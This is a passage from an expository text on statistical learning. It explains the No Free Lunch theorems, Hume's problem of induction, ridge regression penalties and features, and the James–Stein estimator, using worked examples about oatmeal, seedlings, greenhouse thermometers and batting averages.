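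A learner that predicts the minority verdict has the same table with all the signs reversed. It beats the majority learner for 182 target functions and loses for 74. These counts can differ because they come from averages over training sets, where only the total gains and losses have to match. For one fixed set of training data, the numbers of functions do match, as in Wolpert's summary that, "loosely speaking", there are "as many" targets that favour one algorithm as the other.

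*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same balance for probability distributions. For every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" distribution, with the labels of the test points swapped, on which it does badly.

### The Bayesian form

A Bayesian who wants to avoid any inductive bias might start with a uniform prior, which gives every target function the same probability. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that if there are k labels and the Bayesian has seen m of the n inputs, the posterior is uniform over the kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that fit the data.

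In the oatmeal example, each function starts with probability 1/256. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the function gives to the six observed verdicts, which is 1 if it agrees with all of them and 0 otherwise. Four functions stay at 1/256, and dividing by their total of 4/256 gives each a probability of 1/4. The reeking bowl is tasty under two of the four, so its probability of being tasty is 1/2, the same as before the first breakfast.

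A uniform prior over functions treats the eight verdicts as eight independent tosses of a fair coin, so observing some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the others, just as draws from the urn didn't change predictions under the monkey prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation to Boole in 1854. A century later, Carnap described the corresponding rule as "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

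A uniform prior over the proportion of tasty kinds seems as uninformed as a uniform prior over functions, but it allows learning from the six bowls. Suppose each kind is tasty with the same unknown chance, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the second urn. After six bad bowls, Laplace's rule gives each untried kind a 1/8 chance of being tasty. The verdict "neither is tasty" has probability 7/9, each mixed verdict has 7/72, and "both" has 1/36. The expected error is now 1/8 for the first prediction in the opening table and 7/8 for the third.

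*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the general point as an inner product, a sum of products of matching entries in two lists. One list gives the probability of each target function once the data are in, and the other describes the learner. If the learner predicts "neither is tasty", its errors on the four targets are (0, 1/2, 1/2, 1). The inner product of these errors with the probabilities (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is 1/2, and with (7/9, 7/72, 7/72, 1/36) it is 1/8. How well a learner generalises depends on how well the two lists align, and the designer controls only the list that describes the learner.

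### The worst-case version

A second theorem with the same name needs no average over target functions in its conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider learners whose training examples and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Take any learner for yes-or-no labels, and any number of examples m smaller than half the number of inputs. Then there is a distribution such that

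1. some function predicts every label correctly, and
2. with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the examples, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

The error here is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Since a perfect function exists, another learner that happens to favour it would succeed at this task.

Suppose there are 2m inputs, all equally likely. The learner draws m examples, so it misses at least m of the inputs. For any missed input, we can pair up the target functions so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both functions produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction on the missed input, and it is wrong for exactly one of the two. Averaged over all the functions, it is wrong on each missed input half the time. The missed inputs are at least half of the total, so the average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.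 The error on the worst function is at least as large as the average, so it is also at least 1/4.

An expected error of 1/4 implies the theorem's bound, that the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Let q be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The expected error is then at most q + (1 − q)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

If three training examples are drawn at random with replacement from the eight inputs, any given input is missing from the sample with probability (7/8)³, or 0.67. For every learner, then, some target function gives an expected error of at least half that, 0.335. With k times as many inputs as examples, the general lower bound is 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 1/4 for k = 2 and 0.495 for k = 100.

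Hirata (2026) checked the argument with a computer proof assistant in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. The formal version requires at least one training example and some technical conditions on what counts as an event. It gives a slightly stronger result than the textbook, with an error strictly above 1/8.

*Understanding Machine Learning* then applies the theorem to classes of functions. If there are infinitely many inputs and the class contains all functions, no learner can guarantee a low error with high probability on every distribution, however many examples it gets. The same proof works for a smaller class that contains every possible labelling of some 2m inputs. The book concludes, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Mitchell's learner with all 2⁹⁶ rules about Aldo's water sport could fit any labelling of the days, so its surviving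 rules split evenly on every unseen day.

The proof assumes that all 2m inputs occur equally often, but real inputs are uneven, which often makes learning easier than the proof suggests. If two kinds of oatmeal make up 99 per cent of breakfasts, memorising the verdicts on those two is nearly enough. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) extends the worst-case theorem to uneven distributions, where the amount of data a learner needs grows with the exponential of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the data are spread. Wolpert's version still applies when inputs are uneven, because it allows any distribution of inputs and scores only the unseen ones.

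### How the two versions differ

Wolpert's theorem shows that all learners have the same total error on unseen inputs when it is summed over all target functions. The worst-case theorem shows that each learner fails on some target function, which does not rule out one learner being better than another on every target function.

Suppose a learner sees an odd number of examples drawn at random, and its error is measured on fresh draws from the same distribution. Predicting the majority label among the examples is then at least as good as predicting the minority label for every distribution, and better whenever one label is more common. Under Wolpert's assumptions, the two learners have the same average error, because the minority learner does better on the 5–3 and 4–4 splits. Measured over all eight bowls, it does worse than the majority learner on the 5–3 splits and equally well on the 4–4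 splits, so its advantage on these splits comes only from leaving out the bowls already tasted.

The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* complains that people routinely cite Wolpert for the claim that no model can always be best, which the worst-case theorem supports much better. It also warns against using the worst-case theorem to show that one popular method can't always beat another. The learner that wins in the proof already favours the right answer, so its win is no evidence about any two methods that people actually use. That seems right, and it means the theorem can't settle whether ridge regression beats a particular rival on a particular kind of problem.

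### Are all algorithms equivalent?

Wolpert summarized his theorem as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average", and "on average" is essential. In his 1996 paper he wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice, only that nobody can prove otherwise without assumptions about the targets.

The most direct objection is that averaging evenly over all target functions already assumes that learning is impossible. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts the conservation law but calls it "relevant only in a uniformly random universe". The Bayesian calculation supports this objection, because under the even average each unseen label is a fair coin toss whatever the data, and no method can predict that better than chance.

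Wolpert argued that even if the real distribution over target functions isn't uniform, without evidence, the departure from uniformity could as easily favour algorithm A as algorithm B. He also proved a matching result for averages over priors instead of functions. He therefore considered the uniform case typical, and held that anyone using a particular algorithm had to show that the true prior suited it.

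Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not accept the burden. The average over priors also weights its cases evenly, so the same question arises about it. They add that many of Wolpert's critics conceded too much by replying that the world is regular. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, for instance, assumes that real-world learning tasks are a special subset to which the law does not apply. That may well be true, but it needs the very justification Wolpert was asking for. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would instead ask him why anyone should assign probabilities to learning situations at all. If these probabilities are degrees of belief, few philosophers or statisticians still think that reason requires a uniform prior. If they are physical chances, someone needs to explain the process that generates target functions.

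This objection defeats the claim of equivalence, but not the weaker statement they put in its place: no learner that works from data alone is universal, because for any such learner there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. The two untried bowls show this without any weights. Each of the four possible predictions is wrong about both bowls under one of the four verdicts, and the opposite prediction is right about both under that verdict. They also cite results by Belot on predicting endless sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. In some of these settings, every learner has a rival that succeeds in every case where it does and in others too, so some learners are better than others, though none is best.

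Their main positive point concerns the many standard methods that are not "data-only" because they also take a model, which the user supplies. For example, one method takes a list of rules from the user and picks the rule with the fewest training errors. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. For 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples that is about 0.06, whatever the distribution is. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, is guaranteed to come equally close to the worst rule on the list. Given the list, it would be strange to call the two methods equally justified.

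The guarantee is consistent with the theorem because it depends on N. If the list contains every rule for 20 yes-or-no attributes, the bound is about 19, which guarantees nothing because an error can never exceed 1. If the list is short, even its best rule may be bad. The same applies to ridge regression, where the user chooses the features and λ. The method can be sound, but the reasons for choosing particular features, or for pulling coefficients towards zero, have to come from elsewhere.

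### Hume's problem

The demand for a justification is much older than machine learning. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that, however often we have seen two things occur together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases beyond our experience. Logic cannot show that the unobserved will resemble the observed, because it would not be a contradiction if it didn't. Experience cannot show it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed.

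The No Free Lunch theorems correspond to the first half of Hume's argument. They show that for any learner, there is a logically possible target function on which it fails. They don't address the second half, which is whether past success could justify a learner. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* goes too far when it concludes that Wolpert's result "calls the whole of science into question". If anything calls science into question, it is Hume's circularity argument, and Wolpert's counting neither depends on that argument nor strengthens it.

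The theorems assume more constancy than Hume did. A kind of oatmeal that tasted bad on Monday will always taste bad, but the learner still knows nothing about the kinds it hasn't tried. So besides assuming that nature is constant, one has to say which inputs resemble each other. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) credits the philosopher Nelson Goodman with the sharper point that the respects in which the future will resemble the past are themselves a choice, and that induction doesn't justify that choice.

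Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a philosophical response that drops the search for a single general principle. Elliott Sober argued that Hume wrongly moved from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs". On Sober's view, a gardener who predicts growth from warmth relies on beliefs about plants, not on a belief that the universe is uniform. This matches how people justify a statistical model in practice. It doesn't defeat the sceptic, as Sober himself stressed, because the beliefs about plants rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. The justification becomes a regress instead of a circle, and after a step or two the question is no longer about machine learning but is Hume's original one.

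### A test for explanations

Even without a solution to Hume's problem, we can use the theorem to rule out bad explanations of why a learning method succeeds. For example, the ability to approximate any function is often cited but can't fully explain why neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, learn well. An explanation that mentions only the learner applies equally to every target function, and for most target functions the learner does no better than chance on unseen inputs. A lookup table can represent all 256 possible sets of verdicts on the oatmeal, but it gives no prediction for the two untried bowls. Several other families of methods can also approximate any continuous function, and many of them predict much less well in practice.

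An explanation that passes the test names a regularity in the targets and the feature of the learner that favours it. The test also rules out the goal of a learner that generalises correctly in every setting, because no such learner exists. The usual defence of ridge regression, that the penalty "prevents overfitting", fails the test too. The penalty reduces the variance of the coefficients whatever their true values, but in the greenhouse example it lowered the total error only when the true effect of the gap between the thermometers was small.

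## The theorem under squared error, and what "small coefficients" means

The counting proof for the eight bowls of oatmeal treats all wrong answers alike. That suits a question like "tasty or not?", but statisticians usually judge ridge regression by squared error, which makes a prediction of 7.5 centimetres for an 8-centimetre seedling a small mistake and a prediction of 2 a large one. Under squared error, the No Free Lunch theorem fails in its strict form. Averaged evenly over all target functions, some learners have lower errors than others, but the learners with the lowest errors ignore their data.

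### Which error measures the theorem covers

A loss function assigns an error to each pair of guess and true outcome. Each guess therefore has a list of errors, one for each possible outcome. With three possible outcomes and zero-one loss, the list for every guess is 0, 1, 1 in some order. A loss function is homogeneous if every guess has the same list, apart from the order. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) states the theorem for any homogeneous loss function.

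The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks homogeneity is too strong a requirement when guesses can be fractions. If the outcome is 1, a guess of 0.9 is better than a guess of 0.1, but a homogeneous loss function gives both the same loss. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, therefore concentrates on weakly homogeneous loss functions, where the lists of losses may differ as long as they have the same total. One example is absolute error on yes-or-no outcomes, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A guess of r has a loss of 1 − r when the answer is yes and r when it is no, so the total is 1 for every r.

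With a weakly homogeneous loss function, all learners still have the same average error, but not the same spread of errors. In the example of the person who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, three mornings give eight possible histories. The table compares any rule that gives definite answers with two that may answer "one half".

| Rule for guessing | Total absolute error in the eight histories | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
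|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule with definite answers | 0 (once), 1 (three times), 2 (three times), 3 (once) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The majority verdict so far, or one half if there is none | 0.5 (twice), 1.5 (twice), 2 (four times) | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Always one half | 1.5 (eight times) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The hedging majority rule can do very well and never does very badly, but it does slightly worse than chance in half of the histories. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) reports the same pattern in a computer simulation of all 1,024 yes-or-no sequences of length ten, where the opposite rule's results are exactly reversed: it can do very badly, never does very well, and does slightly better than chance in half of the sequences. Anyone who cares more about avoiding very bad results than about the average could reasonably prefer the majority rule.

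In the last column, even the averages differ. Guessing one half gives a squared error of 1/4 for either outcome, while guessing 0 or 1 gives errors of 0 and 1, which average 1/2. Squared error is therefore not even weakly homogeneous.

Schurz writes that only zero-one loss is homogeneous, which is true for errors that grow with distance along a line but not in general. Suppose the outcome is one of the twelve hours on a clock face, and the error is the distance round the dial, or the square of that distance. Every guess is exactly right for one outcome, one hour off for two outcomes, and so on up to six hours off for one, so the strict theorem holds. Squared error breaks the theorem on a line with two ends because a guess near the middle can never be as far off as a guess near an end.

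### A free lunch for caution

Suppose the possible outputs are −1, 0 and 1 and every target function is equally likely. At an input the learner has not seen, each output then has probability 1/3 whatever the training data were. The expected squared error of a guess g is

[(g + 1)² + g² + (g − 1)²]/3 = g² + 2/3.

The best guess is 0, which has an average squared error of 2/3, while guessing 1 or −1 gives 5/3. Averaged over all target functions, a learner that always answers 0 therefore beats one that always answers 1. The theorem rules out such a difference under zero-one loss.

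Under squared error, the expected error of a guess is its squared distance from the average of the possible outputs, plus the variance of those outputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example in which inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone would guess that 0 goes to 0. If all functions are equally likely, that guess has an expected error of 111, and the best guess is 9, with an expected error of 30. The best guess would still be 9 if the learner had seen seventeen other numbers go to themselves.

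Wolpert examined such cases in *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995) reported that under squared error, unlike under zero-one loss, some distinctions between algorithms hold without any assumption about the target. But each algorithm performs the same on average as a "randomized" version of itself, so he held that it still has no first-principles justification.

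Suppose the outputs at inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, and ridge regression fits a single coefficient, as for the seedling. The coefficient is 6/(14 + λ), so the prediction at input 4 is 24/(14 + λ). Without a penalty, the prediction is 1.71 and its expected error is 3.61. With λ = 10, the prediction is 1 and the expected error is 1.67. With λ = 100, the prediction is 0.21 and the expected error is 0.71. The expected error keeps falling towards 2/3 as λ grows, so the best penalty is infinite, which makes ridge regression predict 0 at every input.

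Reversing the sign of every prediction doesn't change the expected error, because only the square of the guess enters the formula. With λ = 10, the reversed learner predicts −1 at input 4 after training on three outputs of 1, and its expected error is also 1.67. Under the even average, making small predictions lowers ridge's expected error, but making them in the direction of the data has no effect.

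This result favours ridge regression over least squares, but it would be a mistake to defend ridge with it, because the same argument supports shrinking all the way to zero. The argument also works only if the possible outputs centre on zero. If seedlings can be anything from 0 to 20 centimetres tall, the best guess for every unseen week is 10, and shrinking a prediction of 8 towards zero makes it worse.

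Wolpert and Schurz disagree about whether the theorem assumes a uniform prior. Wolpert calls the uniform prior a mathematical tool and says that reading it as an assumption about knowledge is a category error. Schurz replies that summing evenly over all functions is the same calculation as taking an expectation under a uniform prior. The dispute makes no practical difference under zero-one loss, because someone with a uniform prior has no reason to choose one learner over another. Under squared error, such a person should always predict the middle of the range. Nobody who fits models does this, so a uniform prior over functions does not describe their beliefs, whether or not the theorem assumes one.

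### One coefficient for every input

Real targets may be easier to learn than the average over all possible targets, weighted equally. A moderate penalty might then help a learner generalise, depending on which features the coefficients multiply. Suppose the gardener gives every week its own coefficient, with a feature that equals 1 in that week and 0 in all others. This model can express any rule that links weeks to heights, so the penalty supplies all of the inductive bias.

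The ridge sum now falls apart into one piece per week. For a week with a single measurement y, the piece is (y − c)² + λc², which is smallest at

c = y/(1 + λ).

For a week without a measurement, only the penalty λc² remains, and the best c is 0. With λ = 1, the measured heights of 2, 4 and 6 centimetres give fitted heights of 1, 2 and 3, and the prediction for week 4 is 0. The same data and the same λ gave a prediction of about 7.5 when all weeks shared one slope. If the gardener measured a hundred seedlings in week 3, the fitted height for that week would come very close to their average, but the prediction for week 4 would still be 0.

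This learner is Mitchell's rote learner with a default answer. It prefers small coefficients as strongly as any other ridge learner, but it does not generalise, because what it learns about one week does not affect its predictions for any other. At unseen inputs it gives the answer that was best on an even average over functions. So a preference for small coefficients is not enough to produce generalisation. Ridge regression generalises through features that several inputs share, and the penalty controls how heavily it relies on them.

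If the gardener includes both the shared slope and the separate weekly coefficients, ridge with λ = 1 gives a slope of 1.75 and weekly coefficients of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. The prediction for week 4 is 7 centimetres, all of it from the slope, because the coefficient for week 4 is still 0. Ridge relies mostly on the slope because one slope can fit all three heights with a smaller penalty than three separate coefficients.

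Columbia University's lecture notes contain an inequality that explains the difference. Write φ(x) for the list of features at input x and w for the list of coefficients. Then

|w·φ(x) − w·φ(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of its sum of squares. Short coefficient vectors therefore force similar predictions at inputs with similar features. With the single feature "week", weeks 3 and 4 are 1 apart and weeks 3 and 400 are 397 apart. With a separate feature for every week, any two weeks are √2 apart, so week 4 resembles week 3 no more than week 400 does. Small coefficients amount to smoothness only if the features already place similar cases close together.

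### How a penalty links one output to another

The normal prior behind the ridge penalty makes this exact. A prior on coefficients is also a prior on functions, since each draw of the coefficients gives a function. Generalisation depends on the covariance of the outputs at two different inputs, which measures how much they tend to be high or low together before we see any data.

With one shared slope b, whose prior has mean 0 and variance τ², the outputs at x and x′ are bx and bx′. Their covariance is the average of bx × bx′, which is τ²xx′. With a separate coefficient for each input, the outputs are independent draws, and the covariance is zero whenever x and x′ differ. That is the normal-prior counterpart of tossing a separate fair coin for each bowl of oatmeal. For a general list of features with prior variance τ² on each coefficient, the covariance is

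k(x, x′) = τ²[φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …].

Statisticians call this function the kernel. Suppose a learner has made one measurement y at x, with noise variance σ². Its prediction at x′ is then

y × k(x, x′)/(k(x, x) + σ²).

Suppose the gardener has measured only the week-3 height, 6 centimetres, and τ² = σ² = 1, so λ = 1. The variance for week 3 is 9 and its covariance with week 4 is 12, so the prediction for week 4 is 6 × 12/(9 + 1) = 7.2 centimetres. If the covariance were zero, the prediction would be zero whatever the measurement.

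In the greenhouse, the covariance between two days' growth is τ² times the sum of two products, one for each thermometer, of its readings on the two days. Suppose both ends are 1 above average on one day, and on another day one end is 1 above and the other 1 below. The products are 1 and −1, so the covariance is 0. Ridge therefore learns nothing from days when both ends are equally warm about a day when the heater fails at one end. Its prediction for such a day depends on the tiny differences between the two thermometers in the training data.

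The penalty can also change the covariance without any change in the features. The Columbia notes describe a model with a constant and 64 waves, cos(jx) and sin(jx) for j from 1 to 32, and a penalty that charges j² times as much for the coefficients of the j-th pair. The fast waves become expensive. For two inputs a distance d apart, the covariance is proportional to

1 + cos(d) + cos(2d) + … + cos(32d) with equal charges, and

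1 + cos(d) + cos(2d)/4 + … + cos(32d)/1024 with charges of j².

Both models can express exactly the same functions, and both prefer small coefficients. But on a range of inputs that repeats every 6.28, the correlation between function values at points 0.1 apart is about −0.02 with equal penalties on the coefficients and 0.95 with unequal ones. A measurement therefore has almost no effect on the prediction at a point 0.1 away in the first model, but largely determines it in the second.

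The notes include an exercise on whether ordinary ridge regression could achieve the same effect with different features. It could, if cos(jx)/j and sin(jx)/j replaced cos(jx) and sin(jx). To produce cos(32x) at full height, the coefficient must then be 32, and its square is 1,024, the same penalty as before. Dividing a feature by a number is the same as increasing the penalty on it, and this happens by accident whenever someone changes the units.

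### Units and features

Suppose a delivery van takes 2 minutes per kilometre, or 0.002 minutes per metre. Both rates describe the same function, but the squared coefficients are 4 and 0.000004, so the ridge penalty on the first is a million times as large. The table shows how the choice of unit changes a prediction when trips of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres have taken 2, 4 and 6 minutes and λ = 1.

| Unit of distance | Coefficient for 2 minutes per kilometre | Its square | Ridge's predicted time for a 4-kilometre trip |
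|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 8.00 minutes |
| Kilometre | 2 | 4 | 7.47 minutes |
| Thousand kilometres | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.0001 minutes |

Least squares gives 8 minutes in every row because it does not penalize the size of a coefficient. With one feature, changing λ easily corrects for the unit, since ridge in metres with λ = 1,000,000 gives the same predictions as ridge in kilometres with λ = 1. With several features in different units, a single λ cannot correct for all the units.

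Suppose the gardener reads the second greenhouse thermometer in Fahrenheit, so that its deviations from the average are 1.8 times as large, and changes nothing else. Least squares still puts all the weight on the first thermometer. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gave coefficients of (1.04, 0.86) before, and now gives (0.66, 1.29) with the second coefficient converted back to the old scale. The second thermometer gets about twice the weight of the first, although the data slightly favour the first, because the penalty for an effect of a given size is now 3.24 times smaller if the effect goes through the second thermometer.

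The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient then measures the change in the outcome per standard deviation of the feature, so recording a distance in metres or kilometres gives identical results. The gardener's rescaling, which made the squares of each thermometer's readings add up to 1, has the same effect up to a common factor.

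Standardising stops the penalty from depending on the choice of units, but it assumes that a typical change in one feature is about as likely to matter as a typical change in any other. Suppose the gardener adds two on-off features, a lamp that is on every other day and a heater failure that occurs on one day in a hundred. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. After standardising, the penalty for an effect of one millimetre of growth is about 25 times as large for the lamp as for the heater failure. That may be sensible, since a rare event can have a large effect, but it may also lead the model to attribute one day's noise to the heater failure. The assumption also changes with the sample. After a heatwave, the temperatures have a larger standard deviation, so the same effect per degree is penalised more.

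The choice of features matters even more than their scale. The awkward rule from the seedling example, 2w + (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3), fits heights of 2, 4 and 6 and predicts 14 for week 4. If that expression is made a feature, the rule has a single coefficient of 1 and a penalty of 1, while "twice the week number" has a coefficient of 2 and a penalty of 4. Ridge with both features and λ = 1 predicts 12.6 centimetres for week 4, even though the data and the preference for small coefficients are the same as before.

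An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a feature without having seen the three weeks first. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a similar example with whole classes of functions on the numbers 0 to 18. It compares the 361 straight lines with 361 cubics that share their leading terms with a cubic fitted to the data. The two classes are equally small, and each does well if it contains the true function and badly on most samples if the other class does. The cubics were tailored to the data, but nothing in the formal description of the two classes marks one of them as natural. We judge week number to be a reasonable feature and the cubic not to be because we know something about plants.

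In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert complains that designers of search algorithms usually leave the probabilities of the possible target functions implicit and defend their methods with informal arguments. A prior on coefficients makes this omission easy, because "normal with mean zero" sounds like a modest statement about some numbers, and you can write it down without looking at the functions it favours.

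Suppose the gardener's ruler has errors with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. Choosing λ = 1 then amounts to giving the slope a prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of half a centimetre a week. The gardener measured growth of 2 centimetres a week, which is four standard deviations from that mean. Half of the functions that the prior generates have a negative slope, which gives the seedling a negative height in every week.

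## Where ridge regression wins and where it loses

Hoerl and Kennard proved that if the linear model is right, then whatever the true coefficients are, some positive λ gives ridge regression a lower mean squared error than least squares. This isn't a free lunch, because the λ that helps depends on those coefficients, which nobody knows. The James–Stein estimator, from 1961, comes closer to one because it needs no such knowledge and still beats the usual estimate whatever the true values are.

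### The existence theorem

Hoerl and Kennard use the letter α for γ, the component of the true coefficients along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. The variance and the squared statistical bias then add up to

MSE(λ) = Σ (σ²s + λ²α²)/(s + λ)².

The slope of this error with respect to λ is

MSE′(λ) = 2 Σ s(λα² − σ²)/(s + λ)³.

At λ = 0 the slope of the error is −2σ² Σ 1/s², which is negative whatever the true coefficients are, so the error must fall at first as λ increases. The squared statistical bias has a factor of λ², so it starts out flat, while the variance drops at once. In the greenhouse with two nearly identical thermometers, the slope at zero is −200. If the true coefficients are (1, −1), a penalty of only 0.0001 lowers the error from 1.005 to about 0.986.

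The slope stays negative as long as λα² is less than σ² in every direction. So any positive λ is safe if

λ < σ²/α²max,

where αmax is the largest component in absolute size. For a truth of (1, −1), the only non-zero component lies along the gap between the thermometers, and α² = 2. With a noise variance of 0.01, the limit is 0.005, and λ = 0.004 gives an error of 0.68. For a truth of (3, −3), α² is 18 and the limit drops to 0.00056. The same λ of 0.004 now gives an error of 1.98, about twice that of least squares.

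| True coefficients | Error of least squares | Error of ridge with λ = 0.004 | Best λ | Error of ridge at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.005 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| (1, −1) | 1.005 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.67 |
| (3, −3) | 1.005 | 1.98 | 0.0006 | 0.95 |
| (10, −10) | 1.005 | 16.8 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

Every set of true coefficients has some λ for which ridge beats least squares, but no single λ works for all of them. For a fixed λ, the squared bias grows without limit as α² increases, while ridge can reduce the error by at most the variance of least squares. In the last row, even a gardener who knew the ideal λ would gain only half a per cent.

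Hoerl and Kennard also worked out a version with a separate penalty for each eigenvector. The best penalty for each is σ²/α², which depends on the numbers the regression is supposed to estimate. They suggested starting from the least-squares estimates of α, but noted that this tends to make the penalties too small because least squares overestimates α² on average.

### Disputes about the 1970 paper

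Hoerl and Kennard motivated ridge regression as a search for the best fit among coefficient vectors of a given length, but they calculated its error with λ held constant. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, objected that these are two different procedures. For a single data set, some λ gives the same result as the length limit, but that λ can change from one data set to another. Suppose the gardener decides in advance that the squared coefficients may add up to at most 1.83. If least squares gives (2, 0), this limit has the same effect as λ = 0.1. If least squares gives (1.1, 0.7), the squares add up to only 1.70, so the limit has no effect.

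Jensen and Ramirez accept that the existence theorem holds for ridge regression with a constant λ, but correctly object that it does not cover estimates of a fixed length. Their objection matters in practice because anyone who picks λ after looking at the data is not using a constant λ either.

They also objected that the ridge coefficient vector does not always get shorter as λ rises. Using data on staff hours at 17 US naval hospitals, they reported that its length fell from 395 with no penalty to 12 at λ = 0.098, then rose to 251 at λ = 1. Kapat and Goel (2010), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, a reply with the same main title, traced the discrepancy to a confusion between two sets of coefficients. On the scale where the penalty applies, the length always falls, because ridge multiplies each part of the least-squares answer by s/(s + λ), which drops as λ grows.

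Jensen and Ramirez had converted the coefficients back to the original units before measuring the length of the coefficient vector. In those units, the coefficient for the average length of a patient's stay was far larger than the others, and it changed sign as λ rose. In their rejoinder in *Anomalies in Ridge Regression* (2010), they wrote "We mostly concede their corrections", but still held that ridge regression as people practise it does not rest on constrained optimisation.

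Their 2008 paper also tested the 1970 claim that, at some λ, the estimates behave as if the predictors were uncorrelated. In the hospital data, the largest variance inflation factor was about 9,600 for least squares, dropped to 9 at λ = 0.01, and rose again to about 450 at λ = 1. The factor is a ratio, so it can rise while the variances themselves fall. Still, a larger penalty does not steadily remove the correlation between the estimates.

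### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose the gardener grows ten crops and measures the yield of each once, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each true yield is its measurement, which gives an average total squared error of 10. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that another estimate has a lower average total error for every possible set of true yields. He and his graduate student Willard James published a simple formula for such an estimate in 1961.

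To use it, the gardener first picks a target t, a guess at all ten yields. With x for the list of measurements, p for the number of means and σ² for the noise variance, the estimate is

t + (1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖x − t‖²) × (x − t).

The gardener moves all ten measurements towards the target by the same proportion, which is larger when the measurements lie closer to the target. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, stress that the target can be any fixed point, however far from the true means. The result needs at least three means, because with one or two, no estimate beats the plain measurements for every possible set of true means.

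The best case is a target that is exactly right. Then x − t is pure noise. Call its squared length S. The squared error of the estimate is

(1 − 8/S)² × S = S − 16 + 64/S.

The average of S is 10, and for ten normal errors the average of 1/S is 1/8. The expected error is therefore 10 − 16 + 8 = 2, a fifth of the error of the plain measurements. The table compares this with a fixed rule that always goes halfway to the target, which is ridge regression with λ = 1 and the penalty centred on the target.

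| Squared distance from the target to the truth | Error of the plain measurements | Error of going halfway | Error of James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 (each crop off by 1) | 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 (each crop off by 10) | 10 | 252.5 | 9.9 |

The method works because noise pushes measurements away from any fixed point more often than towards it. On average, the squared distance from the target to the measurements is 10 more than the squared distance from the target to the true values, one unit for each crop. Moving the measurements part of the way towards the target removes some of this excess, and the formula uses the observed distance to set how far they move.

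A method with a lower average error can still give worse individual estimates. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) simulated James–Stein 100 million times for three means, with the target exactly right. James–Stein had a lower average error than the plain measurements, but it made very large errors more often. If the measurements land 0.1 from the target, for example, the factor in the formula is 1 − 1/0.01 = −99, so the estimate lands 9.9 away on the other side. The usual fix is to replace a negative factor with zero, and the simulation showed no such disadvantage for that version.

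### Baseball players

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* uses shrinkage to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 90 at-bats, with partly simulated data. It moves each player's early average about two thirds of the way toward the group average of 0.254. The total squared error is 0.0218, compared with 0.0425 for the unadjusted early averages. Predicting 0.254 for every player would have given an error of 0.0266, so ignoring the differences between players achieves most of the improvement.

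The gain was uneven. In 1,000 simulated repetitions, the estimates were worse for four of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst hitters. Roberto Clemente had a true average of 0.346, and the typical error in estimating it rose from 0.049 to 0.077. According to the chapter, a baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league for several years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.

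### Why James–Stein does not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for a uniform distribution on learning problems. The James–Stein theorem covers a much narrower class of problems, in which each measurement equals the unknown quantity plus normal noise of known variance. The gardener has measured all ten crops and wants better estimates for those same ten. The James–Stein theorem does not cover an eleventh crop, whereas the No Free Lunch theorem concerns only performance on unseen cases.

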